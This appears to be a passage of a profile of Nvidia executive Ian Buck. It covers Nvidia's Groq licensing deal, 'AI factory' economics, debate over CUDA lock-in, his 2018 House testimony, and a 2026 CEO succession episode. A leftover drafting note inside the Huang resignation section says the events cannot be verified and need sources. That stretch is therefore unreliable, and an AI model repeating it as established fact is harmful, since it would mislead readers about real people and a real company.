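Nvidia's newest approach divides the work between two kinds of chip. Goldman (2026) reported in *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. Groq's chip, the LPU, keeps parameters in on-chip memory, which Buck said was seven times faster than a GPU's memory. But each LPU holds only 500 megabytes, compared with 280 gigabytes for a Rubin GPU, so running a large model on LPUs alone takes dozens of racks.

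In the combined system, the LPUs run the experts, and the GPUs handle the calculations that depend on the user's earlier text, which can take up a lot of memory. Buck said two LPU racks and one Vera Rubin rack could produce about 1,000 tokens a second for software agents that exchange messages without waiting for people. He also said most AI services do not need this speed and would gain nothing from the extra racks.

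### Planning for models that do not exist yet

Buck told the Bank of America audience that a company spending a billion dollars on a data center needs about five years to earn the money back. AI models change much faster than that. Five years earlier, he said, Nvidia had been launching its A100 chip and he was still talking about ResNet, an image-recognition network. Nvidia also has to settle its designs well before customers can buy them, so it is planning for models that nobody has built yet.

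Nvidia builds some systems that are larger than current models can use. In March 2026 Buck said that Nvidia had a working prototype with 576 GPUs joined by NVLink, though "the models today don't benefit from that". He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since researchers won't design a model for a machine they don't expect to have. Later plans put 144 GPUs in one rack and connect as many as 1,152. Nvidia also announces some chips years in advance so that researchers can plan for them. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in November that a version of Rubin for scientific computing would ship in 2028, with more than 50,000 general-purpose cores compared with about 28,000 in the current Rubin.

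At the AI Infrastructure Summit, Buck presented CPX, a chip designed to speed up the processing of very long inputs before a model starts to answer. In March 2026 he told reporters that Nvidia had postponed it to focus on the LPU. He said CPX was still a good idea, but it shortened only the wait for the first token, which customers could also shorten by using more ordinary GPUs.

Nvidia also commits money early. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter ending October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. If demand fell, the company would have far less freedom to change its plans than it had with CPX.

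### The "AI factory"

Nvidia calls a data center built for AI an "AI factory". *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency* (Gayton, 2026) describes an interview at a CoreWeave event in which Buck said that the factory's product was tokens "instead of cars or devices or PCs". The factory uses electricity to produce tokens, so the operator's income depends on how many tokens it can sell for each unit of power. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks, for a 100-megawatt factory. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the factory.

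Buck used DeepSeek's R1 to explain why he expected demand to grow. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and he said it produced about 13 times as many tokens as an older model, Meta's Llama 70B. It also cost $1 per million tokens, compared with 60 cents for Llama. Thirteen times as many tokens at the higher price gives nearly 22 times the revenue per question, which Buck rounded to 20. The calculation assumes that people will pay for long reasoning on questions they used to ask a cheaper model, and that competition won't push the price down.

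The factory comparison helps explain why Nvidia sells whole systems, but it is less convincing as accounting. Buck told the CoreWeave audience that these data centers are "not cost" but "appreciating" assets. Yet a year earlier he had talked about earning back the money within five years. Nvidia also now releases new chips every year, each meant to make tokens cheaper than the last, which should reduce the value of older machines.

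Buck's view has some merit, because better software can raise the output of GPUs a customer already owns. He said in March 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had taken four months to make DeepSeek-type models run four times faster on existing chips. But rivals' customers benefit from better software too, and the price of a token tends to fall as software gets faster everywhere.

Nvidia has since extended the idea beyond the rack. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) described a $500 billion financing initiative and a plan to supply power at 800 volts. By October, the company was also entering the market for data center land, power connections and buildings, according to *How NVIDIA is Navigating the Next Phase of the AI Boom* (Miller, 2026).

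### Does CUDA lock customers in?

CUDA is free but proprietary, and Nvidia supports it only on its own GPUs. Critics say this makes customers dependent on one supplier. In 2024 France's competition authority listed the AI industry's reliance on CUDA among its concerns. Investors often praise Nvidia for this dependence. *Who would be next CEO at Nvidia?* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes the eToro analyst Josh Gilbert describing CUDA as the platform "that keeps developers tied to Nvidia's chips".

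Brook did not tie developers down in this way, since its programs also ran on ATI's cards.

How hard it is to leave CUDA depends on the program. AMD offers a very similar language called HIP and tools that convert CUDA code to it, and a simple kernel such as `scale_add` needs hardly any changes. Carefully tuned code is harder to move. For example, a programmer may have arranged the work around Nvidia's groups of 32 threads, while AMD's main data center chips use groups of 64. Many programs also call Nvidia's libraries, and each library needs an equally good substitute.

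Buck called DeepSeek "one of the best CUDA developers out there" and praised how closely its engineers had tuned their software to Nvidia's GPUs and network links. They got excellent performance, but they would have to redo much of that work for another company's chips.

Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use frameworks such as PyTorch, which also run on AMD's and Google's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own processors, and Amazon announced the fourth generation of its Trainium chip in December 2025, according to The Next Platform. Startups such as Cerebras sell chips for inference, where rivals see their best chance of competing with Nvidia.

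Buck replies that customers stay because the platform is more useful. He told the Bank of America conference that a chip designed for one model can be very efficient, but a data center has to run many models, including ones that appear years after it opens. He also said that most of the improvements to Nvidia's platform come from the AI companies that use it. In the March 2026 press session, he complained that people like to talk about who has the faster chip, while he asks "who's got the better software ecosystem?" Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made a similar case that June, arguing that selling a complete data center set Nvidia apart from companies that sell only chips (Keating, 2026, *NVIDIA @ BofA Global Technology Conference 2026*).

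The Groq deal weakens part of this argument. In June 2025 Buck warned investors about specialized chips, and six months later Nvidia paid $20 billion for the technology behind one, Groq's LPU. The deal suggests that general-purpose GPUs alone were not good enough for the fastest inference, though Buck's position is still defensible because the LPU works alongside GPUs that can run anything. In his newsletter Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson called Nvidia's new range "Hotel California," describing it as an attempt to serve every need and keep every customer.

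Nvidia also points to the parts of its system that it has opened. It publishes Dynamo, its software for dividing inference among many chips, and Buck said that about a third of the contributions come from outside the company. NVLink Fusion lets other companies' CPUs and AI chips connect to Nvidia's GPUs. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) also reported on open rack designs. These steps give customers more choice about what surrounds the GPU, but do little for a customer who wants to replace the GPU and keep the CUDA code.

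Nvidia's finances are consistent with both views. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so it kept about three quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. A company with close competitors could hardly charge so much. But we can't tell from the margin how much of this pricing power comes from CUDA and how much from faster hardware or a general shortage of AI chips.

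Hyperscalers have their own chips and the engineers to write software for them, yet they bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in one quarter. This suggests that CUDA is not the only thing keeping them as customers. However, they bought some of those GPUs to rent out, and cloud customers often ask for Nvidia because their own code depends on CUDA.

These smaller customers probably depend on Nvidia the most, because they can't afford to maintain their software for several kinds of chip. The largest AI developers have more freedom. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

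## Testimony, public statements and the 2026 search for a chief executive

### The February 2018 hearing

On February 14, 2018, Buck testified about AI before the House Subcommittee on Information Technology. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Will Hurd, planned three hearings and wanted this one to teach members the basics before they questioned federal agencies. The other witnesses were Amir Khosrowshahi, chief technology officer of Intel's AI products group; Charles Isbell, a professor at Georgia Tech; and Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The official transcript is the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018).

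Buck used much of his five minutes to describe what AI could do for the government. He said agencies had made $144 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2016, while PayPal had used AI to halve its fraud rate. He added that maintenance typically made up at least half the cost of a major weapons system, and that General Electric was saving $5 million a year per plant by predicting faults in gas turbines. He also listed cyber defense and the early diagnosis of disease as possible uses.

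He then made three requests. First, he wanted faster supercomputers and more money for AI research through bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. He argued that government money had paid for the first neural network in 1950 and that DARPA's competitions had given America its lead in self-driving cars, but that US research funding was now roughly flat while other governments raised theirs. Second, he wanted every major agency to invest in AI by consulting experts and recruiting or training data scientists. Third, he asked the government to open up its data so that researchers could train new systems on it.

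All three requests would have helped Nvidia sell GPUs. Buck told the subcommittee that America's fastest supercomputer used 18,000 of them, and that Nvidia was working with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to train federal employees in AI. But Isbell and Etzioni, who weren't selling chips, also asked for more research money and more open data. Robin Kelly of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how much the government should spend. Buck gave no figure. Etzioni said "much more than China", and Khosrowshahi thought raising a budget from $3 billion to $6 billion would be hugely effective.

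The witnesses differed more when Hurd asked what kind of research to fund and which data to release:

| Witness | Research to fund | Data to release |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, Nvidia | Causes of bias; AI for climate, weather and drug discovery | All of it, but especially healthcare data |
| Khosrowshahi, Intel | New chip technology, including quantum and light-based computing | Weather records and other data with no private information |
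| Etzioni, Allen Institute | Common sense, language, and systems that learn from less data | Papers and data from publicly funded research |
| Isbell, Georgia Tech | Systems that keep learning and live alongside people for decades | All of it |

Buck reasoned that companies would design better neural networks without public money, because consumer products such as speech recognition and translation paid for the work, but that science needed public money because it had less commercial appeal. Etzioni replied that companies would leave a great deal of basic research undone, and gave common sense as his example. Buck's argument has held up better, since companies later built language models with much of the everyday knowledge Etzioni had in mind.

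Buck warned that opening the government's records would not be enough, because they were badly organized and someone would have to clean and label them before a neural network could learn from them. He acknowledged that health records were sensitive but argued for opening them, saying "the problem is too important, the opportunity is too great." He did not explain how to protect patients, and when Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about privacy, only the other three witnesses answered.

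### Bias, jobs and safety

Kelly asked what biases the witnesses had seen as a result of the AI industry's lack of diversity. Buck gave no example. He said there was "nothing biased about AI in itself as a technique" and that bias came from the data, which a good data scientist would examine from every angle. He recommended traceability, which means recording each change to the data and the network. If the finished system produces a bad judgment, its developers can then find where the bias came in.

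Isbell agreed about the data but did not think the technique was neutral. He said that even a hammer is biased, because it is good only for certain jobs. When he was a student at MIT, his colleagues' face recognition software had failed on him because the people in their pictures had much lighter skin than he did. Researchers could also introduce bias through the questions they chose to ask.

Isbell wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, such as why an applicant received a high risk score. That would help the applicant contest the score, whereas Buck's traceability mainly helps the developer repair the system. Etzioni warned against requiring transparency by law. He asked members whether they would rather have their child diagnosed by a transparent system that was 80% accurate or an opaque one that was 99% accurate.

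The other witnesses also disagreed about regulation, on which Buck took no position. Khosrowshahi asked Congress to use "a light touch". Etzioni opposed rules for AI as a whole but wanted them for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and talking toys, and proposed requiring bots to identify themselves. Khosrowshahi objected that such labels could become as uninformative as California's cancer warnings on coffee.

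No member asked about job losses, but Khosrowshahi raised the subject and supported a bill that would have the Labor Department study it. Isbell expected AI to replace many of the country's 3 million truck and taxi drivers and 3 million cashiers. Buck spoke only of relieving people of mundane work, citing Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze reconnaissance video so that airmen did not have to watch screens for eight hours a day. He recommended it to other agencies as the kind of simple pilot project that worked. Two months later, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting their company's part in the project because they did not want to build technology for war.

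Buck's most detailed answer was on cybersecurity. A startup that worked with Nvidia had told him that leading security software caught about 62% of threats and raised false alarms 2% of the time. The startup claimed that its own AI caught more than 90%, with false alarms below 0.1%. In a million harmless files, that would cut false alarms from 20,000 to fewer than 1,000, which a security team might be able to check. These were the startup's claims about its own product. Buck discussed only defense, while Isbell pointed out that attackers would learn how an AI system worked and change their behavior to fool it.

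Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked how many years it would take for AI to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Khosrowshahi said more than 20. Etzioni thought a machine would pass much sooner, because the test mostly measured human gullibility. He thought true human-level intelligence was at least 20 to 25 years away. Buck said the question was "equivalent to worrying about the overpopulation of Mars", a comparison that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had popularized. When Massie pressed him for a number, Buck said "decades".

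Etzioni was right about the test, since language models were passing versions of it by 2025. Buck's answer was common among AI researchers in 2018, and he may have been thinking of human-level intelligence in general, but it was a poor forecast of how fast the technology would move. He seems to have become more cautious since. At the Bank of America conference in 2025, he said predicting the future was one of the hardest parts of his job because "AI is always surprising us", according to AsiaOne.

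Fortune included Buck in a 2025 list of rising executives and wrote that he had also advised the White House on AI, but did not say when or what he advised. It may have been referring to the White House summit on AI and American industry in May 2018, three months after the hearing.

### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, and Harvey Jones, a longtime director, became the board's first chair. The board said it would consider internal and external candidates to succeed Huang.

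[Note: I can't verify these events, and they need sources before publication.]

On November 17, NPR reported Huang's statement that he would be "honored" to return and the board's answer that it did not intend to reinstate him (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026, *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Jones gave analysts the same answer on that day's earnings call.

The board changed its mind within a week. *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days* (Petrone, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times reported an approach to Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm. On November 23, Haas extended his contract at Arm until 2033, and Nvidia's directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

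Nvidia said that the board had met with Huang several times and was satisfied with his candor and ability to lead. It said that information from senior US officials had also made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Donald Trump told CNBC that his own assurance had settled the decision. The board's investigation into the intelligence operation was still under way.

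### Why forecasters favored Buck

Huang had never named a successor. In an October interview, he had said he hoped the next chief executive already worked at Nvidia (Scribner, 2026, *11 names to watch in the Jensen Huang succession search*). But *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit* (Tully, 2026) reported that none of his 60 or so direct reports was a clear heir and that many ran fairly narrow parts of the business.

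Many analysts thought the company needed an engineer. Josh Gilbert of eToro told Reuters that Kress was the obvious person to steady Nvidia for a while. But because Nvidia's advantage came from technology, he said, the board would probably want someone like Buck in the permanent job. Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities called Buck "the strongest long-term internal candidate" because of CUDA and the hyperscale business. Boloor worried more that Nvidia would lose Huang's ability to see where computing was going. Buck's early work on GPU computing is some evidence that he shares this ability, although he had Huang's money and support for most of it.

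In *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*, Cameron (2026) ranked Buck first of five candidates. Cameron quoted Tae Kim, who wrote a history of Nvidia, as saying that Buck had the engineering knowledge, close relationships with data center customers and respect of employees that the job required.

Prediction markets also favored him. Traders in these markets buy contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. On November 12, Polymarket's odds were 30% for Buck, 21% for Kress and 19% for Huang staying in the job, according to EconoTimes' *Ian Buck Leads Nvidia CEO Succession Market With 30% Reading* (2026). The Action Network, a betting news company, put Buck's chance at about 36% by combining Polymarket's odds with those of a rival site, Kalshi, and giving more weight to the site with the better record on science and technology questions.

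These numbers are weak evidence. Reuters noted that few people were trading on Buck's market, so one person could have moved the price with a small bet. The traders had probably read the same analysts as everyone else. Even if Buck did have a 36% chance, someone else would probably get the job.

### The other candidates

Kress had been finance chief for 13 years and had joined Huang on every earnings call. Scribner reported that she was the only executive besides Huang with much visibility across the company. The usual objection to her was her finance background. Armina Rosenberg, whose fund Minotaur Capital owns Nvidia shares, suggested that Kress and Buck could run the company together for a time, with Kress overseeing finances and Buck overseeing products and technology.

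That proposal points to gaps in Buck's experience, as he has worked only at Nvidia since Stanford and has never run a public company. Scribner also stresses that the next chief executive would need political skill to deal with regulators and international tensions, and Buck's experience in that area was modest compared with Huang's.

Haas had already led a listed company and worked at Nvidia for seven years. But Umoh pointed out in *Who inherits Jensen Huang's empire?*, a Fortune article about outside candidates, that Haas left in 2013, before AI transformed the business. Lisa Su had rebuilt Nvidia's rival AMD and would have been hard to lure away.

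Trump's choice was Tim Cook, who had led Apple as its value rose from about $350 billion to nearly $4.7 trillion. Cook was an unusually close precedent because he had also taken over from a famous founder, Steve Jobs, but he was still Apple's executive chairman. Nvidia's co-founder Chris Malachowsky knew the company's technology as well as anyone but was no longer much involved in daily management.

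Buck, Kress and Haas did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment, so it is unclear whether Buck wanted the job.

### Did the board think any insider was ready?

After Huang's return, Umoh argued in *The career dilemma facing Nvidia's executive bench after Jensen Huang's return* that the board "appeared to regard no internal candidate as ready" to take over permanently. This is an inference, as the board published no assessment of Buck or anyone else. The reported approach to Haas supports it, because a board satisfied with an insider would have had less reason to look elsewhere so soon.

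But the search lasted only 11 days, and choosing a chief executive usually takes months. The directors may never have considered Buck in any depth. They were also under pressure from the president and from prominent shareholders, who had urged them not to rule out Huang's return. They might have reinstated Huang even if they had thought Buck was ready.

Petrone, an executive coach, concluded that the board had no options left and would now find it harder to challenge Huang. Umoh thought that senior executives were unlikely to reach the top job soon and that rival companies might try to recruit them.

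### Buck's Washington keynote

Buck still had the same title on December 1, when he spoke in Huang's usual keynote slot at Nvidia's conference in Washington. The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the speech in 陈 (2026), *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”*. Huang spent the day answering questions from members of Congress behind closed doors. Nvidia had scheduled presentations by four vice presidents in place of his speech, as the South Korean outlet iNews24 reported in 박 (2026), *트럼프가 강조한 '초지능' 띄우는 엔비디아…젠슨 황은 美 의회로*. Buck's appearance in the slot was therefore not necessarily a sign of promotion.

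Buck repeatedly used the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and described building it as an industrial project. He said that American investment in the infrastructure for it had reached $600 billion in 2026 and accounted for a quarter of the country's economic growth, with far more investment to come. The growth figure depends on how one counts imports. Much of the equipment in an American data center comes from Asia, and money spent on imported chips and servers does not add to US output.

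Buck also said Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. At 72 GPUs per rack and 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, those racks add about 180 megawatts of electricity demand every month. He argued that data centers should become an asset to the power grid by using less electricity when the grid is short of it. In an early test, the British cloud company Nscale cut its GPUs' power use by 25% after a signal from the grid. Such cuts can reduce the number of power plants needed for peak hours, but a flexible data center still adds to total demand.

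Buck's main announcement was the DSX POD, a data center in shipping containers that Foxconn will build in Houston from early 2027. He said customers could have one running within 14 days of delivery, compared with about six months for conventional construction. The 14 days do not include finding a site or getting a grid connection, which can take years.

In 2018 Buck had asked Congress to support AI for science at the Energy Department's laboratories. In the speech, he reported that Nvidia was involved in all 14 projects in the second phase of the Genesis Mission, the department's program for that purpose. He had also wanted to train data scientists in 2018, and by 2026 Nvidia needed electricians as well. With a local branch of the electricians' union, the company planned specialized training for about 6,000 of them in the first year, plus an introductory course for about 2,400 apprentices.

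Buck did not discuss export controls in the remarks that 陈 reported. Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China through other countries and had called Huang as the only witness at a public Senate hearing on the subject two days later.
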